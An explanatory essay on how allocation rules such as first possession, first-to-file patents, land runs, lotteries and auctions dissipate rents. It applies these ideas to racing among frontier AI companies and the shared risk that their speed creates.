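# Allocation rules that remove the payoff from getting there first in frontier AI

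## Why does rewarding the first arrival waste resources?

A priority race is a contest in which the reward depends on arriving before rivals. Inventors race for patents, fishing crews for fish, and sports fans for places at the front of a ticket queue. Every such race has an allocation rule, which decides who gets a scarce thing. One such rule is first come, first served, and others are the lottery, the auction and the quota, a fixed share of a total that an authority assigns before the contest begins. Economists have argued since the 1960s about how much of a prize's value contestants use up trying to be first, and governments have changed the rule in several fields, hoping to save some of that value.

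A frontier AI company, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Training is the long computation that produces a working model from data, and deployment is putting that model into use, by customers or inside the company that made it. Both need compute, which means chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety all use the same chips, so compute used for one is unavailable for the others. If the first company to reach a new level of capability wins a lasting commercial lead, these companies are in a priority race too.

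### First possession and rent

Lawyers use "first possession" for the ownership version of first come, first served, in which the first person to take or claim a thing owns it. Bouckaert (1999) observes in *Original Assignment of Private Property* that people follow the rule without any law when they choose parking places and restaurant seats. Roman law applied it to wild animals and abandoned goods. The US Homestead Act of 1862 let a family claim 160 acres of public land for about ten dollars and five years' residence. The rule appeals to people partly because anyone may enter, whatever their class or religion, and partly because it is simple. The legal scholar Richard Epstein defended it because a single fact, who got there first, usually identifies a single owner. Haddock replied in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* (1986) that any test based on a single measure would do the same,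 including a test of who is strongest, and that Epstein had underestimated the resources people use up in the contest.

That cost comes out of the rent, which in economics is the value of a prize above what it costs to produce or use. If a plot yields a crop worth 300 a year and the labour and seed cost 200, the rent is 100 a year. Whoever gets the plot for free also gets that rent, so people will give up a lot to get it. Rent dissipation is the loss of the rent through what people spend trying to win it.

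In *Establishing Property Rights in Energy*, Anderson and Hill (1981) assume that would-be owners will give up as much as the whole expected gain to obtain a right. An auction transfers that sum to the seller, who can spend it on something else, while a race uses it up. Their example is North Sea oil in the 1960s. Britain's Ministry of Power rejected a cash auction and favoured the companies that promised the most exploration, so each block came to have a "going price" in holes drilled. The minister put the cost of the agreed minimum programmes at 80 million or more. The United States sold its offshore leases for cash until 1977. Both governments limited access to the oil, but Britain awarded it in return for drilling, some of which was probably faster and denser than the oil justified.

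The same distinction explains why more competition does not reduce the waste in a race. When a new firm enters a monopolised industry, the price falls and customers gain more than the old firm loses. A race for a single claim still has only one claim to win after a new contestant enters, and Haddock points out that the entrant only increases the real resources that contestants put into winning it.

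### Identical rivals and the 100-unit claim

In 1968 the economist Yoram Barzel compared the best date for introducing an innovation with the date that competition would produce. Haddock applied the argument to farmland. Eastern farmers earn 200 a year from their labour and equipment. On an empty western plot, big enough for one farm, the same resources would earn 200 in some year t, ten more in each year after it and ten less in each year before it, because the western population is growing. The best plan is to leave the plot empty until t. But whoever holds it at t collects a growing surplus over eastern earnings for ever, so some farmer will move a year early, accepting 190 instead of 200, to shut the others out. Foreseeing this, another will move two years early, and so on until the early losses equal the later surplus. At a discount rate of ten percent, that happens in year t − 10, when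 the western plot earns half of what the farmer gives up in the East. Valued at year t, the losses from the ten early years and the later surplus both come to 1,100, so opening the plot makes nobody richer.

*The Race for Property Rights* (Anderson and Hill, 1990) makes the same criticism of homesteading. A smaller example without discounting shows the logic. Suppose a claim is worth 100 to whoever takes it in year 5, the right time to take it. Each year early costs an ordinary claimant 20 in poor harvests or idle equipment. The last column of the table shows a claimant for whom each early year costs 12.

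| Year of claim | Left for a claimant who pays 20 a year | Left for a claimant who pays 12 a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 80 | 88 |
| 3 | 60 | 76 |
| 2 | 40 | 64 |
| 1 | 20 | 52 |
| 0 | 0 | 40 |

If we leave out the cheap claimant for now, every rival pays 20 for each early year. Anyone who plans to come in year 5 loses to someone who comes in year 4 and accepts a gain of 80. That person loses to a rival who comes in year 3, and so on back to year 0. The winner then spends 100 on five early years to get a claim worth 100, and nobody gains by coming sooner. Sensible claimants still end up here because each move to an earlier year was profitable for the person who made it.

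Lueck and Miceli (2004), in *Property Rights and Property Law*, give the general version. Let an asset's yearly return start at R and grow at rate g, let the interest rate be r (higher than g), and let claiming cost a single sum C. Someone with no rivals waits until the ideal date, when the year's return covers a year's interest on the cost of claiming, or R·e^(gt) = rC. Racing claimants go as soon as the value of all future returns covers the cost, when R·e^(gt)/(r − g) = C. The race therefore happens (1/g)·ln(r/(r − g)) years too early, which is about fourteen years with interest at ten percent and growth at five. Because this gap doesn't depend on R or C, a higher fee for claiming would postpone the race and the ideal date by the same amount.

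These models assume that the winner takes the whole asset and keeps it. Sometimes nobody can fence off the asset, and people can own only what they remove from it, such as the fish they catch or the oil they pump. Lawyers call this the rule of capture. *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (Lueck, 1995) treats it as a separate path to waste. Under this rule, people compete again for every catch and can deplete the stock, whereas a race for land leaves the land intact.

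### When the claimants differ

When the low-cost claimant returns, ordinary rivals are still willing to come as early as year 0, so it comes just before then, spends 60 on the five early years and keeps 40. That is exactly its cost advantage of 8 a year for five years. Lueck and Miceli likewise show for their general case that the low-cost claimant moves an instant before its closest competitor and earns the value of its cost advantage.

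Bouckaert stresses that the waste depends on the gap between the two claimants with the lowest costs, not on the spread among the rest. If one claimant paid 12 for each early year and the next-best rival paid 50, the rival would come no more than two years early, so the first claimant would spend only 24 and keep 76. If a second claimant also paid 12, the two would push each other to come more than eight years early, until the full 100 was gone, however high the other claimants' costs were.

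Lueck concluded from this that where a race is likely, courts and legislatures tend to assign possession when claimants differ most, before the others have caught up. This fits the custom of nineteenth-century sperm whalers, which gave the whale to the crew whose harpoon struck first, as long as that crew stayed in fresh pursuit. A second boat therefore had little reason to join the chase. "Finders keepers" works in a similar way, because chance determines who finds the item, so people can't race to be the finder.

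A cost advantage worth 40 is itself a prize, though, and rivals may spend up to 40 on the equipment or skill that would give it to them, which brings the full loss back. Lueck and Miceli think this extreme unlikely, since talent and luck are hard to buy, but they also expect advantages to shrink as rivals learn to imitate the leader. They cite models of patent races in which contestants know each other's abilities and the weaker ones therefore stay out, so the favourite can proceed at the ideal date. That reasoning only works if rivals must commit money before they know whether they have won. In the 100-unit example, anyone can step in and take the claim, so a favourite who waited until year 5 would lose it to an ordinary rival in year 4.

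Libecap (2006), in *The Assignment of Property Rights on the Western Frontier*, defends first possession partly on the grounds that the winner of a race may also be the most efficient producer. Many statutes require claimants to use the asset, which helps to separate good users from bad ones. Every other allocation rule has its own costs, and he sees no reason to think first possession costs more. The argument about efficient winners holds only to the extent that those who can arrive early can also use the asset well, but a farmer with savings can get through ten lean years more easily than a better farmer without them.

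Scholars still disagree about how much value real races have destroyed. In the literature that Lueck and Miceli survey, some studies of homesteading and western water describe wasteful rushes. Other studies of homesteading, along with studies of mining, patents and the broadcast spectrum, argue that little was lost. Direct measurement is rare. Lueck and Miceli mention one study, by Josh Lerner in 1997, that found behaviour consistent with racing among American disk drive makers.

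### Water in the American West

The most complete case against the pessimistic textbook model concerns rivers. In the eastern United States, owners of land along a stream shared its water. Settlers in the dry West replaced sharing with "prior appropriation", under which the first person to divert water and use it holds a permanent right to a fixed amount. In a drought, holders of older rights take their full allowance before holders of newer rights take any. Because this rule applies first possession over a vast area, the model predicts a ruinous rush.

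Leonard and Libecap (2015), in *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource*, studied some 7,800 rights in eastern Colorado and found "no basis for rent dissipation, even in a rush to claim". They argue that the region was enormous, few claimants arrived in any year, and none of them knew where the good diversion sites were. Early claimants paid more to search but could choose the best sites, while later ones could learn from the earlier results but had fewer good sites left. Arriving early therefore produced useful information about the sites, whereas in the 100-unit example it secures only priority. The conclusion holds as long as searching reveals what a site is like, the site stays that way, and neighbours respect the claim. The second condition failed when drought came. Settlers who had measured a stream in wet years had overestimated its flow, claimed too much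 and built too many ditches, so some value was lost.

A later draft, *Economic Analysis of Property Rights* (Leonard and Libecap, 2015), tested for a benefit that the simple model leaves out. Early claimants' searches and ditches lowered the cost of claiming for later ones. Secure priority also made it easier for settlers to build together. Average investment in infrastructure doubled, with long-run gains of more than $100 an acre. The published version, *Collective Action by Contract* (Leonard and Libecap, 2019), likewise attributes the investment to rights to a definite amount of water, which were safe from later arrivals and could serve as the basis for contracts.

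This is good evidence that first possession worked better than the rule it replaced, but weaker evidence that nobody came too soon. The comparison is with sharing the stream, not with an auction or a planned opening, and the model in the second draft takes arrival dates as given. Colorado also had many claims of varying quality and few people to take them, which protected the settlers. Those conditions are missing where many similar contestants want one prize whose value they all understand.

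### Three separate harms

Rewarding the first arrival wastes resources because contestants spend effort on beating each other. Fans who queue before dawn see the same football game they would have seen if everyone had come later. In a patent race, several teams pay for research but only one gets the patent, so the winner can profit greatly while the contestants as a group earn only ordinary returns.

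Arriving too early wastes resources through bad timing. In Haddock's example, only one farming family goes west, so no effort is duplicated, but the family grows a poor crop for ten years when it could have grown a good one in the East. A rule can prevent this harm without preventing wasteful spending. If an official opens the claim at noon on a fixed day in year 5, nobody can own it too soon, but everyone has a reason to buy a faster horse, as settlers did for the Oklahoma land runs.

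A race can also harm people who never entered it. Lueck and Miceli give the example of settlers who divert a river to establish a right to it and harm life downstream. The two arguments that limit wasted spending do not limit this harm. Contestants will not knowingly spend more than the prize is worth, so in the 100-unit example they can waste at most 100, but the harm to bystanders has no such cap. Differences between claimants do not prevent it either, because the claimant who pays 12 a year saves 40 of the 100 but still arrives five years early, slightly sooner than identical rivals would have. Some claimants may even have low costs because others bear part of them. If each early year really costs 20, and 8 of that falls on neighbours whose wells run dry, the neighbours lose the same 40 that the claimant keeps, and the whole value of the claim is again lost.

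For frontier AI, the danger here is a catastrophic failure or a loss of human control over a model. Gan treats it as a risk that every company shares, and uses "hazard externality" for the risk that one company's speed adds for its rivals. The company leaves this added risk out of its own decision. The harm to third parties is wider, because it includes losses to people with no stake in any AI company.

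### What a rule can change

A head start is the time by which one contestant arrives before the next. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how strongly the chance of winning depends on that head start. At κ = 0 the prize is a lottery that ignores arrival dates, and at a very high κ the first to arrive is almost certain to win. Gan suggests that κ falls between these extremes in a market where being early helps but customers can still switch to a later model. The prize share, π, is the part of the industry's total value that goes to the winner alone.

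Suppose an official awards the 100-unit claim in year 5 by drawing a name from everyone who has applied by then. The winner still receives 100, but arriving early no longer improves anyone's chances, so nobody has a reason to do it. Suppose instead that the first arrival still wins, but the title expires after the owner has collected 40, and the remaining 60 goes to the public. Ordinary rivals will race for the 40, which covers the cost of arriving two years early. They will arrive in year 3 and use up the 40 in doing so, but the public will still receive the 60.

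Haddock uses this kind of expiry to explain why patents and copyrights have limited terms. He would not cut those terms to zero, because some prizes do not exist until someone looks for them. If a fifteenth-century monarch had announced that explorers could not own the new lands they found, few ships would have sailed. For things that people can already describe, such as a plot of land or a block of seabed, he prefers that the state take title and auction it at the right time. The state cannot auction an invention this way because, as Bouckaert puts it, the auctioneer would have to invent it first in order to define it.

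In Gan's model of AI companies, the two quantities multiply, so reducing either to zero removes the reward for beating a rival. The hazard externality would remain, because a company with nothing to gain from being first would still count only its own share of the risk its speed creates.

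## Did first-to-file end the race for patents?

A patent lets its owner stop everyone else from making, using or selling an invention, usually until twenty years after the application date. If two people invent the same thing independently, only one of them can own that right. For more than two centuries the United States gave it to the first to invent, and since 2013 it has given it to the first inventor to file an application. Inventors still raced after the change, but to file first rather than to invent first.

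### How first-to-invent chose between rivals

American law divided inventing into conception, which meant forming the complete idea, and reduction to practice, which meant making it work. As Abrams and Wagner explain in *Poisoning the Next Apple?* (2013), the inventor who was first to make the invention work normally won the patent. A rival who finished later could still win if they had the idea earlier and could show "reasonable diligence", which meant steady work on the invention since before the other inventor conceived it. Inventors who had abandoned, suppressed or concealed their work could not claim to be first.

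Inventors proved when they had made an invention with laboratory notebooks, emails and other dated records, and their own word was not enough without supporting evidence. When two applications overlapped, the patent office could open an interference proceeding to decide who had invented first. It presumed that the first to file had also been the first to invent, so the later filer had to prove otherwise. Mark Lemley and Colleen Chien, whose work Abrams and Wagner summarise, looked at 100 priority contests and found that the later filer won 43 percent. An earlier reduction to practice settled most cases, so the elaborate rules on diligence and concealment seldom mattered.

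Thompson and Kuhn (2017) report in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?* that fewer than one percent of applications ended up in an interference, for which typical attorney fees were above $650,000. In fiscal year 2007, only seven proceedings gave the patent to the second filer. They conclude that the American system was already first-to-file in practice. If so, we should expect the reform to have had modest effects.

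That argument may go too far, because a rule can influence people who never end up in a dispute. Chakravarty points out in *The America Invents Act and Innovation by Small Entities* that some applicants may have stayed away because they expected to lose an interference. An inventor with a good notebook could also take longer over an application, which would not show up in a count of proceedings.

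### The switch of 16 March 2013

President Obama signed the Leahy-Smith America Invents Act in September 2011, and its new priority rule covers applications filed on or after 16 March 2013. Supporters wanted fewer lawsuits over invention dates and a system that matched the rest of the world. The rule still requires the winner to be an inventor, so someone who stole the idea can't win by filing quickly. The Act replaced the interference proceeding with the derivation proceeding, in which an applicant tries to show that an earlier filer took the idea from her.

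In *Strategic Scientific Disclosure*, Valentine, Zhang and Zheng (2024) use an example of two biologists working on the same gene-editing technology to show how the winner can change.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1 January | Biologist A makes the discovery and records it in her notebook |
| 1 March | Biologist B makes the same discovery independently |
| 10 April | B files a patent application |
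| 10 May | A files a patent application |

A gets the patent under first-to-invent because her notebook shows she was two months ahead, but B gets it under the new rule because B filed a month sooner. A could have protected herself by publishing. The Act gives inventors a one-year grace period, so if A had published her discovery on 1 April and still filed on 10 May, B's application would have come too late. The new rule therefore also rewards the first to publish.

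B's patent gives B the same exclusive right that A would have had under the old rule, so the prize share, π, has not changed. The filing date now matters more, so contest sensitivity, κ, has if anything risen for the period between discovery and application. Inventors rushed to file before the reform, and Chakravarty's monthly counts show a large spike in applications in March 2013. Canada had made the same switch on 1 October 1989, and in the month before, the number of applications that later became patents jumped to 3,400, twice the usual level.

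Miyagiwa (2015), in *The 2011 America Invents Act*, modelled how the switch from first-to-invent to first-to-file affects research. Two companies each choose how much to invest in a research facility, and investing more improves their chance of making the discovery. A company that succeeds can file at once or improve the invention first, which it would do if it had no rival. But neither company knows whether the other has already made the discovery, so under first-to-file, a company that delays filing to improve its invention may lose the patent. Under first-to-invent, its notebook protects its claim while it works. In the model, the switch lowers investment in research or leaves it unchanged, except in special cases.

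Miyagiwa counts lower investment against first-to-file, but it is not always a loss. The model builds on a 1979 model by the economist Glenn Loury, in which racing companies invest more in research than is good for society. Some of the spending that first-to-file removes could therefore have only duplicated a rival's. A stronger objection to first-to-file is that it leads companies to file too early, before anyone has improved the invention.

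### What happened in Canada

Lo and Sutthiphisal (2009), in *Does it Matter Who Has the Right to Patent*, used Canada's switch to first-to-file to test such predictions. They compared how many patents industries in Canada and the United States produced for a given amount of research spending between 1983 and 1994. Their baseline was Americans who patented in Canada, since a change in Canadian law should affect them less. The switch did not raise Canadian research effort or change the total amount of patenting. It had a small negative effect on industries that sold mainly at home, and it shifted patents from independent inventors and small businesses to large corporations.

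Abrams and Wagner examined that shift more closely using about a million patents from applications filed between 1984 and 1993. They compared the share that went to individuals before and after October 1989, and used the United States, which kept its old rule, to control for trends common to both countries.

| Share of patents granted to individuals | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
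| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | 10.77% | 8.32% | −2.45 |
| United States | 17.34% | 16.39% | −0.95 |

The Canadian share fell by 1.5 percentage points more than the American share, a difference equal to about 14 percent of the initial Canadian share. Among inventors living in Canada, the relative fall was nearly five points. Patent quality, which Abrams and Wagner measured roughly by the patents' wording, did not noticeably decline.

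Their explanation is that first-to-file favors claimants with lower costs. When the filing date has little effect on who wins, neither a large company nor an individual inventor has a strong reason to hurry. When the date decides the winner, both want to file sooner, but the company has patent lawyers on staff, while the individual has to find one and pay perhaps $7,000 to $12,000 for an application. The company therefore wins more often, for reasons unrelated to who is better at inventing.

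It is harder to say how much of the fall came from the priority rule, because Canada made other changes on the same day. It introduced annual fees for keeping a patent, let applicants postpone examination for years, and changed the patent term from seventeen years after grant to twenty years after filing. The new fees alone could have discouraged individuals. Lo and Sutthiphisal tried to address this by counting Canadians' patents in the United States, where the Canadian fees did not apply, and found that individuals and small businesses patented less there too. Abrams and Wagner doubt that this solves the problem, because many Canadians file in both countries and a higher cost at home could discourage them from filing in either. Canadians could also still use first-to-invent by applying in the United States, an option Americans did not have when the United States switched in 2013.

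Both studies found that patents moved towards large companies. Neither measured what inventors spent on speed, which is the waste that a change of rule might reduce. Lo and Sutthiphisal found that research effort didn't rise, but the race to the patent office could still have become more expensive, because a company can hire more lawyers to file sooner without spending more on research.

### American evidence after 2013

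Congress asked for a study of how the Act affected small businesses. Lerner, Speen and Leamon reported in *The Leahy-Smith America Invents Act* (2015) that it was too soon to tell, because the patent office had processed so few applications under the new rule.

Chakravarty later compared applications filed between 2008 and 2016 by large and small applicants. Small applicants include individuals, universities and businesses with fewer than 500 employees. After March 2013 the average small applicant's filings fell by about four percent relative to those of large applicants. The direction matches the Canadian results, but his quarterly estimates show small applicants' relative filings already falling from 2010, before Obama had signed the Act. Some of the four percent therefore probably continues an older trend. The Act also created cheaper ways to challenge granted patents, which could have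 affected small applicants differently.

A US Census Bureau working paper, *Property Rights, Firm Size and Investments in Innovation* (2025), uses the bureau's surveys, which ask companies how important patents are to their business, instead of relying on patent counts. Among companies that value patents, the Act reduced investment in innovation at smaller ones and increased it at larger ones. Miyagiwa's model has two identical companies, so it could not predict this split. The split fits the cost explanation better, since an inventor who expects to lose the race to the patent office has less reason to start.

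Valentine and colleagues provide the best evidence that the contest took new forms. They studied publicly listed American companies from 2008 to 2015 and identified the technologies where each company lagged. For example, they classed IBM as a laggard in aeroplanes and helicopters because the field accounted for only 0.004 percent of its patents, against 9.4 percent of Boeing's, even though IBM had a very large number of patents overall. After the Act, companies filed fewer patents in their lagging technologies and were more likely to leave them completely. They also published more scientific papers in those areas.

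Publishing gives research away, but it may also let a laggard that can't win a patent stop a rival from winning it, because nobody can patent what someone else has already made public. Under the old rule, this worked only until the rival had a dated record of the invention, but now it works until the rival files. After the Act, companies in the same fields as the laggards did receive more rejections because their inventions were judged obvious or not new.

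Valentine and colleagues found no difference in publishing before the reform, and the effect was weaker at companies that had already filed widely abroad and so were already used to first-to-file. Both results make it more likely that the rule caused the change in publishing. Neither shows whether the change harmed society. Other researchers can use the published findings for free, even though the companies published them to block a competitor's patent.

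### How many patents come out of races?

On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for the telephone, but only Bell became famous for it. To find out how common such coincidences are, Thompson and Kuhn searched more than four million documents from patent examiners for cases in which an examiner had rejected part of an application because another one, filed no more than eighteen months earlier, already covered it. The patent office normally keeps an application secret for eighteen months, so a second applicant can file without knowing about the first.

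By that measure, 10 to 11 percent of patents are in races. In 2005 the share was nearly 16 percent in computing and about 5 percent in biotechnology. The method misses contests in which one side gave up before filing, and it includes applicants who did not know they were competing, so the figure is a count of near-simultaneous inventions rather than races.

To measure the benefit of winning, Thompson and Kuhn narrowed the window between filings to six months. They argue that chance largely decides who files first over so short a period, since a lawyer's illness could reverse the order. The hundred biggest patenting companies in their sample won about half of these races, as would be expected by chance. Winners were 11 percent more likely than losers to build on the invention in later patents, and did 14 percent more of this follow-on work. The losers' later patents were further from the original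 idea, which suggests that the losers were inventing around the winner's patent.

These effects are noticeable but much smaller than the winner-takes-all prize in most models. About two-thirds of losers still got a patent, though a narrower one. In April 2005 Cardiac Pacemakers filed an application for a way of sensing activity in the nervous system, and eight months later its competitor Pacesetter filed one for a heart stimulator. Both applications covered techniques for identifying cardiac events, and both companies received patents, though the examiner refused some of what Pacesetter had asked for. Winning a single race also had no visible effect on a company's total research spending or profits, because large companies win and lose many races. A start-up with only one invention can't offset a loss with other wins, and the averages are a poor guide to the rare patent that is worth as much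 as a telephone company.

All the patents in this sample predate the new rule, so the study can't show whether the number of races rose or fell after March 2013. Nobody seems to have made that comparison with the same method.

### Letting the loser use the invention

A patent race would matter less if the person who came second could still use her invention. American law allows this in limited circumstances through prior-user rights, which protect someone who was using an invention commercially before another person applied for the patent. Congress created this defence for business methods in 1999, and the America Invents Act extended it to every kind of technology. The earlier user may continue without paying the patent owner but gets no right to exclude others.

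The prior-user defence requires at least a year of commercial use before the patent application, so it doesn't help the loser of a close race. Biologist A made her discovery fourteen weeks before B filed, so she would not have qualified even if she had started selling a product on 1 January. The defence mainly helps a company that has used a secret process in its factory for years and then finds that a newcomer has patented it.

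A broader independent-invention defence would protect anyone who made the invention without copying it, no matter how recently. US patent law has no general defence of this kind. If it did, A could sell her gene-editing technology alongside B.

Suppose a company earns 100 if it alone sells an invention, but two companies selling it earn only 35 each because competition lowers the price. Two companies have made the invention and are equally likely to file first. Without the defence, the first to file earns 100 and the other earns nothing, so filing a few days earlier can be worth 100. With the defence, both earn 35, so neither gains by filing first, and customers pay less.

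The defence also gives companies less reason to do the research at all. Before they know who will file first, each can expect 50 without the defence and only 35 with it, so a project that costs 40 would go ahead only without the defence. This is one reason to take seriously Miyagiwa's finding that prior-user rights can make a fall in research investment worse. In his model, these rights do not reverse the effect of first-to-file on investment, and can strengthen it whether it is a rise or a fall.

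Even a broad defence would leave some racing. After a patent application becomes public, a later inventor can hardly prove that she didn't read it, so companies would still want to finish before publication. All those that did would keep the right to use the invention, whatever order they finished in. But they would need dated evidence that they had worked independently, which would bring back the notebooks and some of the disputes that first-to-file removed. Abrams and Wagner also mention sharing the patent itself among inventors who finish close together, much as American drug law lets several generic companies share a period of exclusivity.

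### Duffy's case for racing

In *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents* (2004), the legal scholar John Duffy disputed the assumption behind all these proposals that less racing would be better. A patent lasts for a fixed term, so an inventor who races to get one sooner also brings forward the day when it expires and everyone can use the invention for free. The public therefore gains some of the value that the race takes from the winner.

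Suppose, ignoring interest, that inventing a product costs 60, that nobody will buy it until 2040, and that the patent owner will then earn 10 a year. An inventor with no rivals would file in 2040, collect 200 over twenty years and keep 140 after costs. The patent would expire in 2060. If there are rivals, someone will file earlier and accept fewer profitable years. If only the eventual winner pays for the research, competition can push the filing date back to 2026. The patent then expires in 2046, after six years of earnings that just cover the 60. The inventor makes no profit, but the public gets free use of the product fourteen years sooner.

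Duplicated research reduces that benefit. If two companies each spend 60 and have an even chance of winning, each needs a prize of 120 to break even. They will therefore file no earlier than 2032, and the patent will expire in 2052. The public gains eight years instead of fourteen, and the losing company's 60 is wasted. Duffy's argument is therefore strongest where racing affects the date of a patent more than the number of teams working on the invention.

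First-to-file should strengthen the effect he described, since inventors can no longer hold back an application and rely on their notebooks to prove they invented first. In Miyagiwa's model, the same hurry is harmful because it leaves less time to improve the invention. Whether the earlier expiry or the lost improvement matters more probably varies by technology. An early expiry date is worth far more for a product that will sell for decades than for one that will be obsolete in five years.

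The argument also depends on the patent term starting when the winner files. A settler who claimed land ten years too early owned it permanently, so the public got nothing back for the wasted harvests.

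## What happened when land and radio licences were given out by race, by lot and by auction?

A plot of land or a radio frequency, unlike an invention, exists before anyone claims it, so a government can choose how to hand it out. The United States has tried a race, a lottery and an auction for both. It used all three in Oklahoma between 1889 and 1906. Doing the same for radio took from 1912 to 1994, because Congress relied on public hearings for more than half a century. The lotteries removed the reward for speed, but people then spent heavily to enter them.

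### The Oklahoma land runs

From 1889 the federal government opened parts of Oklahoma to settlers, on land that Native American nations had ceded. The first land run began at noon on 22 April, when a gunshot signalled settlers to race from the border to surveyed plots, most of them 160 acres. Some cheated by slipping across the border the night before, and became known as "Sooners". Kevin Cook's account for HistoryNet describes five or six men claiming the same plot, and quotes a congressman who complained in 1901 that "it takes an army to protect the settlers during the race".

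Allen and Leonard (2020), in *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, studied the timing and location of more than 73,000 homestead claims in five land runs and one lottery. They adapted a model by Yoram Barzel in which people compete by spending time instead of money. Land quality best explained when settlers claimed a plot.

This suggests that people were racing for the good plots rather than for land in general. In one opening, of 3.5 million acres of Cheyenne and Arapaho land, settlers left about four-fifths unclaimed, so anyone willing to take a poor plot had no need to race. Land-grant records also indicate that newspapers greatly exaggerated how many people took part in the runs, so estimates of waste based on those reports are probably too high. But claim dates don't show what people spent on horses, supplies or travel, so they can't be used to estimate how much of the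 land's value the runs used up.

Bohanon and Coelho (1998) were more pessimistic in *The Costs of Free Land*. They modelled both the runs and the lottery that followed, and judged that the costs of competing for the free land, which differed between the two methods, cancelled out some and possibly all of its benefit to participants.

### A lottery for 13,000 farms

In 1901 the Secretary of the Interior, Ethan Allen Hitchcock, wanted to replace what he called "the old method of wild scramble". That summer the government opened to settlers about two million acres where the Kiowa, Comanche, Apache and Wichita had lived. Any head of household aged 21 or over who owned no more than 160 acres could register once, in person, at El Reno or Fort Sill between 10 and 26 July. Clerks alphabetized the applications to catch people who had registered twice.

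On 29 July, boys too young to enter the draw began pulling envelopes from two large revolving boxes in front of El Reno's high school. The first 6,500 people drawn from each box won the right to a farm and chose their land in the order drawn, so having a fast horse gave no one an advantage. Each land office took 125 claims a day, so the choosing lasted about two months, and winners had time to inspect the land first.

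Poulos (2022), in *Gender gaps in frontier entrepreneurship*, reports that about 170,000 people registered, which gave each a 7.7 percent chance of winning a plot. Bohanon and Coelho valued an average plot at $496, roughly what people in the territory earned in a year. That chance was therefore worth about $38, or four weeks' income.

Entrants could easily spend that much. HistoryNet describes a couple aged 82 and 69 who left Kansas by wagon with their two daughters, lost their team on the second day and walked for a month to register in time. At El Reno the temperature passed 100 degrees Fahrenheit, the waterworks failed, and newcomers slept on strangers' porches. Several thousand people were already queuing when registration opened, some for more than a day, although registering early did not improve anyone's chances.

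If the average applicant lost four weeks' income to fares, lodging and missed work, the applicants' combined losses would have equalled the full value of the land. Nobody seems to have recorded the average, but it was probably lower, because most of the first day's winners came from Oklahoma Territory itself, which suggests that many applicants had made a fairly short trip. The lottery ended the fighting over plots, and Hitchcock praised the 151,000 losers for going home quietly. It did nothing for the Native Americans, who had lost most of the land before the drawing began. About 4,000 of them were each entitled to a plot of 160 acres.

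A free farm was also of limited use to someone without money. Winners had to live on the land for three years before they owned it, and writers of the period estimated that starting a farm cost $600 to $1,000, more than the average plot was worth.

In December 1906 the government sold a nearby area, the Big Pasture, by sealed bids. Buyers had to offer at least five dollars an acre and pay a fifth at once and the rest over four years, according to The Legal Genealogist's *Always read the land law*, a blog post about the Act behind the sale. The land office received 7,621 envelopes, some with bids on hundreds of tracts, and sold about 381,000 acres for $4 million. The average 160-acre farm sold for $1,686, so the first payment averaged $337, compared with a homesteader's ten-dollar fee.

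### Why a lottery can waste as much as a race

Suppose a government awards a licence worth 100 by lot, and each application costs 1 in travel and paperwork. With 50 applications, each is worth 2 on average, so more people apply. Applications stop at 100, when each is worth the 1 it costs. Applicants have then spent a total of 100 on a prize worth 100. The lottery therefore wastes as much as the race between identical rivals for the 100-unit claim, even though its contest sensitivity, κ, is zero.

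Different entry rules change that result, as the table shows.

| Entry rule | Applications | Used up in applying | Paid to the public | Left for applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone may apply | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| One application each, 40 people eligible | 40 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Only the first 20 applications enter the draw | 20 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Fee of 4, never refunded | 20 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
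| No resale, ten companies able to use the licence | 10 | 10 | 0 | 54 on average |

Limiting each person to one application cuts the total from 100 to 40 if only 40 people are eligible. If 1,000 people are eligible, 100 of them will still apply and the limit saves nothing. The limit helps most when a few large rivals would otherwise each submit many applications. Two companies free to apply as often as they like would each submit 25, because a twenty-sixth would cost slightly more than the added chance of winning was worth. A limit of one application each would cut their total from 50 to 2.

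A cap on the total number of applications works badly if the government fills the places in order of arrival. With only 20 places, each is worth 5 and the paperwork costs 1, so an applicant will spend up to 4 on getting there early, which brings back the race. If the government picked the 20 applicants itself, people would spend money on persuading it to pick them.

Making the application more demanding doesn't help either. If applicants must submit engineering drawings that raise the cost from 1 to 5, only 20 apply, but they still spend 100 in total. Charging a fee of 4 instead, on top of the original cost of 1, also reduces the number to 20, but 80 of the 100 goes to the public. At a fee of 49, two people apply and the public gets 98, so the lottery is almost a sale.

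A refundable deposit costs applicants only the interest on their money, so by itself it changes little. It can discourage people who have no use for the licence if winners lose the deposit when they fail to build anything. But a winner who can sell the licence to a builder before the deadline doesn't risk losing the deposit.

A ban on resale keeps speculators out more directly. Suppose only ten companies could use the licence, and one would earn 100 from it while the others would earn 60 each. When resale is legal, anyone can apply in the hope of selling to the best company. Under a ban, only the ten apply, and they spend 10 in all. But the best company wins only one time in ten, so the licence earns 64 on average instead of 100. The ban therefore saves 90 in application spending but loses 36 in earnings. A ban that expires after a few years would reduce that loss but attract some speculators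 willing to wait.

### Radio licences, from hearings to lotteries

American radio started with first come, first served. Under a 1912 law, the Department of Commerce protected stations already using a frequency from interference by newcomers. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1998) cites research suggesting that this was a good way to establish the first rights. In 1927 Congress replaced it with comparative hearings, in which rival applicants tried to convince a federal commission that they would best serve the "public interest". The winners paid nothing for their licences. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has been in charge since 1934.

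Hearings rewarded lobbying and political connections. *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011) recounts how Lyndon Johnson, then a congressman, cultivated the FCC's chairman and staff and obtained radio and television stations for his wife for less than they were worth. Hearings were also slow, and by the time Congress acted in 1981, an FCC bottleneck had delayed mobile telephones for more than a decade. The agency planned to issue two licences in each of 734 local markets and warned Congress that holding hearings for all of them would be unmanageable.

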